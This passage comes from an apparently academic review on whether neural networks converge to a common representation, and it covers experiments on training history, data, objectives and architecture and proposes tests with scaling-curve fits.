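LeakyReLU ended with a lower $H$ in all five pairs. The rank test Mutlu used gave $p = 0.0625$, the lowest value possible with five pairs, so the test could not have met the usual threshold of 0.05. The result suggests that neurons that stop learning help preserve the effects of history. But lowering the learning rate from 0.05 to 0.04 reduced the final $H$ by 0.035, nearly as much as the 0.040 reduction from changing the activation function. The size of the remaining difference evidently depends on fairly ordinary training settings.

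### Is the difference due to history?

Mutlu reports no control pair with the same starting weights and the same task order but different randomness, such as a different order of images within each task. Small differences early in training can grow, so such a pair might also end with an $H$ near 0.14. If so, reversing the task order would have no more effect than the usual variation between runs. If the control pairs ended at 0.02, most of the difference would come from the reversed order.

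*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes a related experiment from 2020, in which copies of one network continued training with different random data orders. The experiment tested whether all networks on a straight line between the copies' final weights had low error. For the smallest MNIST network, this held even when the copies separated at the very start of training. Larger networks trained on harder images had to share the first 3% or 20% of training for this to hold. Randomness alone may therefore leave small digit classifiers fairly close together in their weights. This is only a hint, because closeness in weights doesn't determine CKA and Mutlu's network had a different design and training history.

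The missing control matters more for the claim about history than for the question of a common endpoint. The networks' representations did not converge after 50,000 updates on identical data, regardless of what first separated them. This is evidence against a strong pull toward one representation, at least in this setting.

The pairs' behaviour had not fully converged either. After 50,000 updates, the two groups of networks had average error rates of 1.52% and 1.68%, and the networks in a pair disagreed on 2.93% of images. If these rates refer to the same images, pairs could disagree on at most about 3.2% on average, which would happen if the two networks never got the same image wrong. So the networks made nearly the same number of mistakes, but mostly on different images. They had not learned quite the same function, which may explain some of the difference in their representations.

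### How far the result reaches

The experiment comes from a single-author preprint and used small networks on an easy task. Under the contravariance principle, an easy task can have many solutions, so a supporter of the endpoint reading could expect training history to leave traces in a network trained on MNIST but not in a model trained on a wide range of demanding tasks. Training also puts little pressure on a network to reorganise once it classifies nearly all its training images correctly.

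Mutlu didn't use weight decay. Weight decay might have closed some of the gap, as it does in the linear autoencoders that Shi and colleagues studied. Some of $H$ could also come from stretched representations, for which the linear probes can largely compensate. A very weak pull could still bring the networks together after more than the 50,000 updates Mutlu used.

Theory gives some guidance about when a model's training history should affect its final solution. Ger and Barak (2026), in *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, studied simple recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves as they process a signal. Using plain gradient descent, they trained a linear network on task A, then on task B, then on A again. The network returned exactly to its first solution for A, including the values of quantities that don't affect its output.

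The reason is a conservation law similar to the one for autoencoders. Let $z$ and $v$ be the weight vectors that read activity out of the network's state, and $m$ and $u$ the ones that write into it. With infinitely small training steps, the matrix

$$K = zz^\top + vv^\top - mm^\top - uu^\top$$

keeps its starting value, whatever the task. Once retraining has restored the quantities that the output depends on, $K$ forces the others back as well. By the same reasoning, two networks of this kind with the same starting weights but reversed histories should end up alike, provided the final task fixes everything that affects the output.

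When Ger and Barak added random noise to the target outputs, $K$ was no longer constant. The quantities that affect the output barely changed, but the others drifted, including the lengths of $m$ and $u$. These lengths help set the distances between the network's internal states, so their drift can change the representation. Ger and Barak also found that nonlinear networks retain traces of their training more readily than linear ones. Mutlu's networks were nonlinear and trained in finite steps on small batches with momentum, so the conservation law does not prevent their history from affecting them.

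Noise can also make networks more alike. In the linear networks that Ziyin and Chuang studied, the noise of stochastic gradient descent causes a systematic drift towards the same representation in different networks. Bangachev and colleagues doubt that such a simple linear set-up explains the alignment of practical models. The timing partly supports their doubt, because a slow drift among equally good solutions should make networks more alike late in training, when most of the measured similarities had already levelled off.

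Training settings can also produce differences between networks that no linear map would undo. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of one design on the same photographs, varying the starting weights and the learning rate. The networks fell into five clusters that corresponded to their learning rates, although all had similar training loss. Stretching can't explain these clusters, because the measure used to compare the networks ignores stretching.

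The traces of history may shrink as networks grow, even if longer training doesn't remove them. Mutlu tested only one size of network, but in another experiment by Morcos and colleagues, wider networks ended up more similar to one another than narrow ones did. The more similar groups were also more accurate on new images.

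## Experiments that vary data, objective and architecture

Models may have similar representations because their developers build them in similar ways. Most large language models are transformers, they learn from overlapping web text, and laboratories copy one another's training methods. If this common-cause explanation is right, each combination of data, objective and architecture has its own endpoint, and the endpoints are similar only because the combinations are.

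Some language models have overlapping training data. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* that GPT, Jamba, Llama, PaLM and Phi all learned from parts of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. GPT, Llama and PaLM also share Wikipedia and collections of books.

Hardware narrows the range of model designs. Huh and colleagues list this among the limitations of their argument, citing the "hardware lottery", Sara Hooker's term for the advantage a design has when it happens to suit the available chips. A design that needed different chips might work just as well and represent the world quite differently, but if nobody trained it at scale, no survey would include it. Researchers' shared aims could have a similar effect. If most of them try to imitate human reasoning, their models' representations may come to resemble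 those of humans, and so each other, even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

### What each explanation predicts

Two models of a given size will probably be less alike if they learn from different data, whether or not models share an endpoint. The explanations differ on what happens as the models grow. The table gives invented values of neighbour overlap between two models.

| Model size | Same data | Separate data, common endpoint | Separate data, separate targets |
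|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Medium | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Large | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.40 |

Overlap rises in every column, but it is lower when models are trained on separate data. In small models, this gap is 0.15 whether there is a common endpoint or separate targets. In larger models, it shrinks to 0.05 with a common endpoint and grows to 0.30 with separate targets. An experiment on small models could therefore show that data matter, but not whether they would stop mattering at a larger size. Even a shrinking gap would not prove that there is a common endpoint, because it could level off above zero. The same reasoning applies to differences in objective and architecture.

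### Overlapping data

Li, Vu and colleagues trained pairs of networks on datasets of equal size and controlled how many examples the two datasets shared. Both networks in a pair had the same architecture. The networks were image classifiers, small autoencoders that generate images, and small language models trained on either Shakespeare or simple stories. For each setting, they trained ten pairs on images or six on text.

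CKA generally rose with the share of training examples the networks had in common. This held both for new inputs of the same kind as the training data and for unfamiliar ones, such as photographs of house numbers for networks trained on animals and vehicles. The autoencoders were a partial exception, which the researchers attribute to these models' small capacity.

Even when the two datasets had no examples in common, they still came from the same source. Two halves of one photograph collection show different dogs, but the same people chose the categories and gathered the pictures. The experiment therefore measures the effect of sharing particular examples, not a source. Sharing a source matters more for the common-cause explanation, because two laboratories could use entirely different web pages and still both learn from the web. The effect of sharing particular examples should also fade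 as datasets grow, since two large samples from one source have nearly the same statistics. Li, Vu and colleagues did not test this, because they kept dataset size constant.

### Overlapping tasks

The same researchers also varied the task while keeping the images identical. They made 800,000 images that each combine a shape, a digit and a colour, then trained pairs of classifiers to name one or more of these attributes. In the least similar pairs, one network named the shape and the other the digit. In the next group, each network named two attributes, sharing one. In the most similar pairs, both named all three.

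CKA rose as the tasks overlapped more. Average accuracy was at least 98.5% for every task, so the differences did not arise because some networks had failed to learn. Two networks can therefore be trained on exactly the same images, perform almost perfectly and still be less alike because their tasks differ. This supports the claim by Huh and colleagues that shared tasks make models more alike, but it also means that training on data from the same world is not enough by itself to make them alike.

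In this design, the tasks with more overlap were also more detailed, growing from 8 or 10 classes to 80 or 100 and finally to 800. Networks that classify all three attributes might therefore be more alike because they share a task, or because any network that must distinguish three attributes has fewer ways to arrange the images. Testing pairs in which both networks classify only shape would help separate these explanations, since their tasks would overlap completely but be easy.

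Li, Vu and colleagues compared the effects of data and tasks by computing the mutual information between the degree of overlap and CKA. It was 0.360 when only the data varied, 0.566 when only the task varied, and 0.747 when both varied together. They conclude that the combination has the strongest effect. But mutual information, like a correlation, measures how well overlap predicts CKA, not how much CKA changes with overlap. The three figures also come from different sets of images and models, so they can't be used to rank the causes by the size of their effects.

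In one experiment, however, which used two datasets with 100 and 200 classes, pairs of classifiers with fewer classes in common had higher CKA on familiar images. The researchers suggest that networks with more classes in common spread their representations over a wider range. But a wider range alone cannot lower CKA, because CKA ignores overall scale. The test images may explain the result better, since they came from the classes that both networks had learned, and a low overlap left few classes to compare. In the extreme case of two classes, if each network gathers each class into one tight cluster, CKA is close to 1 wherever the clusters lie.

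All these experiments used small networks of a fixed size. They show that data and tasks affect similarity, but not whether either effect shrinks with scale.

### Shared and unique information

Models can also differ because their inputs carry different information. Huh and colleagues found that language models were closer to vision models when the captions used to compare them were more detailed. This test bears on the question only indirectly, because it used models that were already trained and changed only the captions. It shows that poor captions hide some of the existing agreement, but not that training on more informative text would make language models more like vision models.

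Tjandrasuwita and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment*, designed experiments around two factors. The first is how much task-relevant information two kinds of data share. A picture and its caption largely repeat each other, for example, while two sensors in different places may each record something the other misses. The second is how much the two kinds of data differ in form. Alignment depended on both factors, according to the summary in *Back into Plato's Cave*. That paper also cites Hadgi and colleagues, who found weaker alignment for encoders trained only on three-dimensional shapes unless the researchers carefully selected part of the representation.

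If a task depends on information that only one kind of data contains, a model could become better at the task but less aligned with models trained on other kinds. In the earlier example of touch and vision, a vision model that gave more weight to colour would be better at telling a red cube from a blue one but less aligned with the touch model, however large the two models were. The common-cause explanation and the cap proposed by Huh and colleagues both predict this result, so observing it would not favour either one.

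### Familiar and unfamiliar matter

Models of molecules and materials vary more widely in their inputs and training sets. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models. Some take a molecule as input in the form of a string of characters, some take the three-dimensional positions of its atoms, some work with proteins, and some are general-purpose language models. The main score was the nearest-neighbour version of CKA that Huh and colleagues introduced.

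Models with different kinds of input had somewhat similar representations of small molecules. The researchers attribute this to information the inputs share. The molecules were close to their most stable shapes, so a string that lists the atoms and bonds captures most of the information in the coordinates. General language models, though trained on internet text, matched the coordinate-based models about as well as specialised string models did.

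On materials from the large OMat24 collection, models that predicted energies more accurately also had representations more similar to those of the most accurate model, UMA Medium. Edamadaka and colleagues interpret this as convergence toward a shared representation of physical reality. But UMA and many of the other models had trained on OMat24. That training should make a model both better at predicting energies in the collection and more similar to UMA, even without a common endpoint.

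The trend within single families is harder to explain this way. The EqV2 family has three models, ranging from 31 to 154 million parameters. The larger ones predicted energies better, and their representations were closer to those of UMA, which has a different design. Of the study's results, this one best fits a common endpoint, because size increased while the training data and model family stayed the same. However, three sizes are too few to show whether the remaining gap would close.

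The interpretation of another result depends on which models one treats as the standard. MACE-OFF predicted the energies of small molecules well, but its representations did not resemble those of the other accurate models. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that it had settled into a local optimum, a solution better than similar ones but not the best overall. Yet MACE-OFF was trained on small molecules, while many of the models it differed from were trained on materials and might resemble each other for that reason. The local-optimum interpretation has some support, since a rival model did substantially better than MACE-OFF on a broader test of molecules.

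### High similarity without much information

The results were different on OMol25, a dataset of larger, more complex molecules very unlike those most of the models were trained on. Nearly all the models predicted energies poorly, but their representations contained much the same information. Edamadaka and colleagues describe this as a collapse onto a representation that lacks important chemical features.

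As an extreme example, suppose two models represent an unfamiliar molecule only by its number of atoms. Neither can distinguish two molecules with the same number of atoms, yet their CKA is 1 because both leave out the same information.

The collapse was clearer in some measures than in others. The models agreed less about nearest neighbours for the unfamiliar molecules than for familiar materials, but more about overall layout. A researcher using only a global score might have concluded that the models agreed most on the inputs they handled worst. Interpreting a high score therefore also requires knowing how much information about the inputs the representations contain.

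Edamadaka and colleagues argue that similarity between models depends mainly on training data for familiar inputs and on architecture for unfamiliar ones. Models grouped by training set on OMat24, but by architecture on the unfamiliar molecules of OMol25. This fits the common-cause explanation well, since learning from similar examples makes models alike on the inputs those examples cover, and elsewhere their similarity reflects how developers built them. But the pattern describes current models, which the researchers consider limited by their data. More varied training data could make the unfamiliar molecules familiar, and the experiment cannot show whether architecture would still matter then.

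### Different objectives for images

Theory allows two training objectives to have different limits even with unlimited data, so one would like to know how much the objective matters in practice. Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, compared 64 vision models on 23 image collections. They grouped the models by objective:

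- Supervised models learn to classify images from labels.
- Self-supervised models learn from images alone, for instance by matching two altered versions of a picture.
- Image–text models learn to match pictures with captions.

When the researchers mapped the models by similarity, the image–text models and most self-supervised models formed separate clusters. They saw no obvious clusters by architecture or size. The image–text models were the most similar to one another, even when their designs differed.

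The paper's title refers to whether the ranking of model pairs by similarity carries over from one image collection to another. The researchers computed CKA for every pair of models on one collection and then on another, and correlated the two lists. A high correlation means that the pairs most alike on flowers, say, are also most alike on satellite photographs. The average correlation was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124, and it was highest among self-supervised models. The correlation doesn't measure how alike the models are. If three pairs score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on one collection and 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 on another, the correlation is 1, although the models agree much more on the second.

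Models with different objectives had also trained on different data, as Ciernik and colleagues acknowledge. Only image–text models had trained on the largest collections, no image–text model had trained on the standard ImageNet sets, and every model trained on the larger ImageNet set was supervised. The clusters could therefore reflect the training data as much as the objective. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to train all three kinds of model on the same images, each with a caption and a label.

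The same study gives evidence against a simple link between competence and similarity. On ImageNet, many pairs of highly accurate models were quite dissimilar. On narrower datasets, such as those of flowers, accurate models were nearly always alike. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that varied photographs contain more clues, such as the background, so models can succeed in more ways. The multitask argument for a common endpoint predicts that breadth leaves fewer ways to succeed, but it concerns the range of tasks a model must learn, not the range of images in one test. These results do not show whether the differences between objectives shrink as models grow.

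### One kind of prediction task for different encoders

A more controlled experiment starts from different representations and uses them for the same kind of task. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied world models, which are networks that predict how an environment will change after an action. In each model, a frozen encoder, which training did not change, turned video frames into vectors, and a predictor learned to forecast the next frame's vectors.

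The predictors all had the same six-layer transformer design. The encoders were SigLIP (which learns from images and text), MAE (which learns to fill in missing parts of images), ResNet-18 (an older convolutional network) and four sizes of DINOv2. The researchers trained a predictor for each encoder in five simulated environments, including a maze and an object-pushing task. They then measured neighbour overlap with the finished predictor for the smallest DINOv2, which planned best overall.

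Over ten epochs, the predictors for SigLIP and MAE moved closer to this reference in most environments. The larger DINOv2 models were close from early on. ResNet-18 stayed near its low starting level.

The predictors seem to have gained some of their new similarity from training on the prediction task, not just from their encoders, at least when those encoders were transformer-based. After one epoch, the predictors usually agreed with one another less than their encoders did, and in many cases their agreement then rose. As it rose, they did not generally become more like their own encoders.

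This shows a real tendency to converge, but the predictors shared a design, an environment and a training method, so the common-cause explanation predicts much the same result. Their objectives also differed slightly, because each predictor forecast the output of its own encoder. When the researchers extended training to about 50 epochs, the ordering of the models stayed broadly the same, but similarity did not rise steadily, so there is no sign that the models were approaching full agreement. The researchers did not vary the size of the predictors, so the effect of scale in this setting is unknown.

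### The same image drawn in two ways

Shared training methods could also cause convergence, since developers train nearly all large networks by some form of gradient descent. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens under a very different method. Its main example is a small network that draws a skull. The network takes a pixel's position and distance from the centre and outputs the pixel's colour. Running it on every pixel produces the picture, and plotting one neuron's activation at every pixel shows what that neuron contributes.

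The original network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by repeatedly selecting the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues converted it into a layered network, then trained a copy with random starting weights by stochastic gradient descent to reproduce the original's image of a skull. The two images were practically identical.

The networks were very different internally. The evolved network had symmetrical patterns from its early layers onwards, and changing a single weight could open the skull's mouth or make it wink. In the trained network, symmetry appeared only at the output, and changing a weight distorted the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured and entangled, meaning that it stores one regularity, such as symmetry, in several separate places and mixes it with unrelated ones. They found similar contrasts for two other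 images and in networks with a more standard activation function.

The two networks match on every possible input, so more examples of the skull could not make them alike internally. Identical behaviour therefore does not guarantee identical internal structure. However, the evidence is mainly pictures of neurons and the effects of changing weights, which do not translate directly into CKA or neighbour overlap. Kumar and colleagues did check whether a different choice of directions would reveal a tidier structure in the trained network, and still found signs of disorder.

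The difference may come more from searching for a fixed target than from gradient descent itself. In earlier work by Woolley and Stanley, an evolutionary method that aimed directly at Picbreeder images produced larger, more cumbersome networks than the original search had. Picbreeder users had no fixed target, and symmetry appeared among the skull's ancestors long before the skull did. If the search method matters this much, models trained by similar methods could have similar representations because of those methods.

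Drawing a single picture is also a very narrow task, so by the contravariance principle it should have many solutions. Kumar and colleagues leave open what would happen if a network had to draw two skulls, then four, then trillions. It might learn that all skulls are roughly symmetrical and store this once, or it might accumulate more separate fragments. They describe how GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly but failed with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, but they point out that this does not show whether it had a single way of adding or had merely covered more cases.

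### Different architectures with the same data

Some models of matter differ in design but share training data. Two designs, eSEN and EqV2, both have versions trained on OMat24, and the smallest EqV2 is about the same size as eSEN, at roughly 30 million parameters. The representations of eSEN models trained on OMat24 were closer to those of EqV2 models trained on the same data than to those of eSEN models trained on another dataset, MPTrj. On these familiar inputs, then, changing the data made more difference than changing the design, though the ranking does not show how large either effect is. The energies in the two datasets were also calculated with different settings, so models trained on them differed in their targets as well as their examples.

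A comparison within the Orb V3 family suggests that training a model to respect a physical symmetry can make its representations more like those of architectures that guarantee it. Some architectures guarantee that when a molecule rotates, the predicted forces on its atoms rotate with it. Orb V3 does not, but its "conservative" version was trained with a penalty that encourages this behaviour. On small molecules, that version's representations closely matched those of architectures with the guarantee, while the version without the penalty matched them only weakly. Both versions had about 25.5 million parameters and were available with the same training data. The result fits the view that constraints from the world make models converge, although here the models' developers chose to impose the constraint.

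The world-model experiment suggests a stronger effect of architecture, since ResNet-18 never approached the transformer-based encoders. This may be partly because ResNet-18 was a weaker starting point. The table shows the world models' planning success rates in three of the environments.

| Encoder | Maze | Pushing an object | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, smallest | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| DINOv2, three larger sizes | 72–74% | 88–90% | 78–92% |
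| SigLIP | 100% | 68% | 86% |
| MAE | 88% | 72% | 56% |
| ResNet-18 | 76% | 26% | 30% |

In two of these environments, ResNet-18 did much worse than the other models, which could explain its low similarity to the reference, since weak models often differ from strong ones. In the maze, however, it did slightly better than the three larger DINOv2 models and was still the least similar to the reference, so weak performance cannot be the whole explanation. But ResNet-18 also differs from DINOv2 in objective, training data and size, so Li, Ma and colleagues have not isolated architecture as the cause.

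Among language models, Pythia and Mamba came to place the same inputs near each other despite their different architectures, but the overall shapes of their representations stayed different. These comparisons suggest that architecture has less effect on which familiar inputs a model treats as related than on the rest of its geometry. None of them shows the differences due to architecture shrinking steadily toward zero as models grow.

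### Shared data as a sample of the world

Defenders of a common endpoint can accept that shared data make models alike, and see this as part of how models reach the endpoint rather than a rival explanation. Web pages and photographs record the world, so two models that learn from them are learning about the same thing. Huh and colleagues argue that as training data grow, a model that fits the data also comes closer to the process that generated them.

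The reply works if the data are a fair sample. Suppose 5% of sheep are black, but writers mention a sheep's colour mostly when it is unusual, so 40% of the sheep whose colour is described in text are black. An estimate from 100 descriptions will typically be within about 5 percentage points of 40%, and one from 10,000 within about half a point. As models train on more text, their estimates will agree more closely, but they will approach the 40% found in descriptions rather than the true 5%.

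Photographs might give a third figure, say 10%. A language model and a vision model would then have different limits, even though both learned from records of the same sheep. Huh and colleagues expect larger models to reflect the biases of their data more accurately. If so, two large models trained on collections with different biases should each reproduce their own collection's bias, and their representations would stay different. The hypothesis applies only to training data that are sufficiently diverse and lose little information, but this condition is as hard to refute as the cap unless someone says in advance what counts as sufficient.

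The reply becomes testable if its defenders say beforehand which collections are good enough samples of the same world. They could then predict that models trained on separate sources will be less similar than models trained on a single source, but that this gap will shrink toward zero as the collections and models grow. The sources would have to differ in who gathered the data and how, not just in which examples they contain. If the gap stopped shrinking while the models kept improving, that would count against the reply. If the gap closed, shared web data would no longer explain the similarity.

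Even then, the sources might share a bias. For example, texts in two languages might both overreport black sheep. Researchers would also need facts measured independently of the training data, such as actual counts of sheep. Models that learned about the world through different sources should come closer to those counts as well as to each other.

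## How the two readings could be tested against each other

Most existing evidence concerns whether models' representations grow more similar, which both readings predict. Telling the readings apart requires experiments in which a common endpoint would give a different result from a tendency without one. The five tests proposed below are new, though most borrow parts from published work, as noted under each.

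All of these tests need a ceiling, which is the alignment score of two models trained by the same recipe from different random seeds. The ceiling shows how much disagreement chance alone produces. If two recipes lead to the same representation, models trained by different recipes should eventually score as high as models trained by the same recipe.

| Design | Procedure | Main controls | Endpoint reading predicts | Tendency reading predicts, if there is no endpoint |
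|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit against ceiling | Fit curves to the scores of smaller models, then predict larger ones | Same-recipe pairs at every size; several curve shapes | Scores between recipes head for the ceiling, and the ceiling heads for full agreement | Scores between recipes level off below the ceiling, or the ceiling stays below full agreement |
| Displacement and return | Push matched networks apart, then train them alike | Pairs with the same history; runs with and without weight decay | The extra gap closes, at least as networks grow | Part of the gap can remain at every size |
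| Separate causes | Train every combination of two data sources, objectives and architectures | Same-recipe pairs; equal performance; neutral test inputs | The gap due to each cause shrinks to zero | The gap due to at least one cause levels off above zero |
| Stricter criteria | Repeat the comparison from neighbour lists up to full distances | Layers, preprocessing and relative neighbourhood size fixed in advance | Scores on every criterion head for full agreement, more slowly on strict ones | Scores on strict criteria level off, even if those on loose ones do not |
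| Common target | Average the kernels of some model families and score unrelated families against the average | A fixed number of models in each average; a second average from other families | Unrelated families approach the average, which settles as models grow | Families approach different averages, or the average keeps moving |

### Limit against ceiling

Researchers would choose two recipes, such as two training objectives, and train several networks with each at a range of sizes. Pairs with the same recipe give the ceiling, and pairs with different recipes give the score of interest. The researchers would then fit a curve to the scores of the smaller networks and predict those of larger ones before measuring them. A suitable curve is

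$$s(x) = L - A x^{-\alpha},$$

where $x$ is the size of the networks and $L$ is the limit of the score. $A$ sets how far below the limit the scores start, and $\alpha$ sets how fast they approach it.

In an invented example, the ceiling is 0.50 at every size, and each network is ten times as large as the one before.

| Relative size | Scores heading for 0.40 | Scores heading for 0.50 | Difference |
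|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.367 | 0.017 |
| 1,000 | 0.375 | 0.411 | 0.036 |

The distance to the limit halves at every step in one series and shrinks by a third in the other. The first two scores are identical, so measurements at two sizes cannot distinguish the limits. Even at the fourth size, the scores differ by only 0.036. If researchers put the cut-off halfway between them, at 0.393, and want at most a 5% chance of error either way, the standard error of the fourth score must be at most about 0.011. If individual pairs vary with a standard deviation of 0.03, they need eight independent pairs of the largest networks.

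That calculation assumes the researchers already know the two candidate curves exactly. Estimating the limit from the data is harder. If $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ are the scores at three evenly spaced steps, and $\rho = (s_3 - s_2)/(s_2 - s_1)$ is the ratio of successive increases, the fitted limit is

$$L = s_1 + \frac{s_2 - s_1}{1 - \rho}.$$

The fitted limit for the first series is 0.40. If a measurement error raises the third score from 0.35 to 0.36, the fitted limit rises to 0.45. The same 0.01 error in the second series moves the limit from 0.50 to 0.63, well above the ceiling. More model sizes would help, as would more seeds at the sizes that take little compute to train.

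Researchers have more experience with scaling laws, which predict a model's error from its size, data or training compute. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) shows how weakly such data can determine a curve whose limit is a free parameter. In a synthetic example, two curves fitted the data to within 1% of the best possible fit, but when extrapolated to 300 times the range of the data, their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given error differed by a factor of about 75.

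Other work suggests that the problem is worst when measurements stop before the curve bends. *Saturating Scaling Laws for Equational Discovery* (2026) reports that its saturation parameter could not be identified from short runs. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a curve that levels off and a straight line against the logarithm of compute both fitted the same measurements well. Only later measurements distinguished them, and the better predictor varied between training runs and benchmarks.

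Extrapolation sometimes works. In *Predict before you train* (2026), a curve fitted to smaller models of particle physics data predicted the error of five later models to within 1%, even though the largest used 113 times as much compute as any model in the fit. But *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning* (2024) describes a case in which the extrapolated curves for two kinds of model crossed at more than ten times the scale where the actual curves crossed. All these studies predicted performance, and similarity scores may be noisier than performance measures.

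Several precautions carry over:

- Judge curves by how well they predict new models, not by how well they fit old ones, as *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (2022) recommends. A curve with a free limit always fits the old scores at least as well as one with its limit set at the ceiling.
- Try several shapes. *RoboJEPA* (2026) fitted four kinds of curve to robot world models of up to 2 billion parameters and compared their errors on models of 4 and 8 billion.
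- Move the cut-off between small and large models. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) did this at four sizes. Prediction errors stayed low, but one fitted parameter was about 0.35 at three cut-offs and 0.49 at the fourth, so good predictions don't guarantee a reliable estimate of each parameter.
- Report every limit that fits nearly as well as the best one.

Mlodozeniec and Frei provide a method for that last step. They fit curves of the form $E + Ax^{-\alpha}$, where $E$ is the error that remains at unlimited scale. The gap $1 - s$ has the same form, with $E$ as the part that never closes. The method divides the possible parameter values into boxes. After a change of variables, raising any parameter raises every prediction, so two opposite corners of a box bound all the predictions inside it. The method uses these bounds to discard boxes that cannot contain a good fit,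 and keeps splitting the rest. Applied to alignment scores, it would give the full range of $E$ compatible with the data. The proofs require $E$ to be above zero, which excludes a common endpoint, where $E = 0$. However, the software accepts zero, and Mlodozeniec and Frei expect the proofs to extend to that case.

The ceiling matters as much as the curve because the endpoint reading requires scores between networks with the same recipe to rise to full agreement too. If the ceiling stayed at 0.50 and scores between recipes reached it, the recipe would make no difference to how alike two networks are, but different random seeds would still lead to different representations.

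Published comparisons give only rough substitutes for a ceiling. Herbst and colleagues found neighbour overlaps above 0.3 between vision and language models on two sets of captioned photographs, and about 0.5 between models that take the same kind of input. The same-input models had different recipes, so the true ceiling could be higher. Models trained on images and text together don't give an upper limit either, because CLIP and a similar model, SigLIP 2, scored lower than some separately trained pairs. The choice of reference also matters. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, RSA was about 0.95 between vision models of one family and 0.82 between DINOv2 and its successor, DINOv3. A vision–language score of 0.55 is 58% of the first figure and 67% of the second.

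Researchers would also have to hold the test inputs constant. Across 21 language models, Herbst and colleagues found a correlation of 0.66 between MMLU score and overlap with a vision model when they used detailed captions written by people, 0.46 with Wikipedia captions, and 0.26 with short synthetic ones. The correlation was still 0.59 after they shortened the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so caption quality seems to matter more than length.

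The published results are also a poor substitute for a controlled range of sizes. The closest precedent is a line that Koepke and colleagues fitted to older language models and tested on newer ones. But a straight line never levels off, and the newer models differed in much more than size. A family with only three sizes provides little evidence by itself, because three scores will be in increasing order by chance one time in six. Shi and colleagues note this limitation in their own results for two model families.

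### Displacement and return

If training pulls networks toward one representation, it should bring them back together after something pushes them apart. This could be tested with the basic procedure from Mutlu's experiment with reversed task orders, in which two networks start from identical weights, are trained differently, and then receive the same final training. Mutlu also reset the optimiser before the final training so that momentum from earlier tasks could not affect it.

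The version proposed here adds control pairs, which Mutlu's experiment lacked. The two networks in each control pair have the same starting weights and task order, but the images within each early task come in a different random order. Only the part of the gap that exceeds the gap within control pairs would count as an effect of reversing the tasks. Researchers would repeat the comparison in networks of several sizes, with and without weight decay.

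Reversing tasks also changes what the networks can do, at least for a time. A cleaner way to push their representations apart would be to train both networks on the full task with a penalty for similar representations, then remove the penalty. The method for finding alternative solutions in recurrent networks already uses such a penalty. Varying the penalty's strength would show whether representations converge only when they are already fairly similar.

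The prediction depends on how networks are supposed to approach the endpoint. If they approach it with longer training, the extra gap should close at every network size. If they approach it as they get larger, some gap may remain in each network, but it should be smaller in larger ones. Without an endpoint, the gap could stay the same however large the networks are.

A full return would be weaker evidence for a common endpoint than a failure to return would be against it. Both networks are trained with the same recipe in the final phase, so they could return even if each recipe had its own endpoint. If networks still failed to return as they got larger, that would count against a common endpoint even within one recipe.

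Weight decay is worth varying because it removes the influence of the starting weights in linear autoencoders. If the gap closed only with weight decay, the networks would be converging because of the penalty on large weights, and the task alone would not be enough. An endpoint claim could still hold, but only for networks trained with such a penalty.

It may be hard to tell a permanent gap from one that closes slowly. For example, a gap that shrinks in inverse proportion to the logarithm of the number of updates would fall from 0.15 after 10,000 updates to 0.128 after 50,000, and would reach 0.075 only after 100 million. Checkpoints should therefore cover several powers of ten, and estimates of the final gap need the same precautions as estimates of a limit in size.

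### Separate causes

An experiment could combine two sources of data, two objectives and two architectures into eight recipes. Using each recipe at four sizes and from four random seeds would require training 128 networks. Four pairs of recipes would differ only in data, four only in objective and four only in architecture. Li, Vu and colleagues have already varied data and tasks in small networks of fixed size. This experiment would also vary architecture and repeat the comparisons at several sizes.

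The quantity to follow is the shortfall, meaning how far a pair scores below the ceiling for its size. The figures below are invented.

| What differs between the networks | Score, small networks | Shortfall | Score, large networks | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed only | 0.50 | none | 0.70 | none |
| Data | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Objective | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Architecture | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.01 |

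Every score rises, so a survey of these networks would find convergence everywhere. But the shortfalls show that differences in data and architecture matter less in the larger networks, while differences in objective matter just as much as in the smaller ones. If this pattern continued, networks might share an endpoint only with others trained on the same objective.

Researchers should compare the sizes of the shortfalls rather than their shares of the total. The objective's share rises from 48% to 80% in this example, although its effect has not changed. Shares also add up to 100%, so they can't all shrink, even when every cause is weakening.

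The two data sources should differ in who collected the data and how. The test inputs should come from a third source, so that they are no more familiar to one network than to the other. Researchers should also repeat the comparison between networks with equal performance, since a weak architecture can look different merely because it has learned less. They also need some pairs of networks that differ in all three respects. In the small networks, the shortfalls add up to 0.25, so a larger shortfall for these pairs would mean the causes reinforce each other.

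### Stricter criteria

Shi and colleagues arrange criteria of agreement by strength, and their main sequence gives a ready-made series of tests:

1. The list of each input's nearest neighbours
2. The ranking of all other inputs by their distance from each input
3. The order of all distances in the set
4. The distances, up to an overall scale
5. The distances themselves

Exact agreement on one criterion guarantees agreement on every criterion above it in the list. The design proposed here applies all the criteria to the same models at several sizes, with a separate ceiling for each one. If there is an endpoint for full distances, scores should approach full agreement on every criterion as the models get larger. If scores approach full agreement only on the first three, the models share an endpoint for relations but not for distances.

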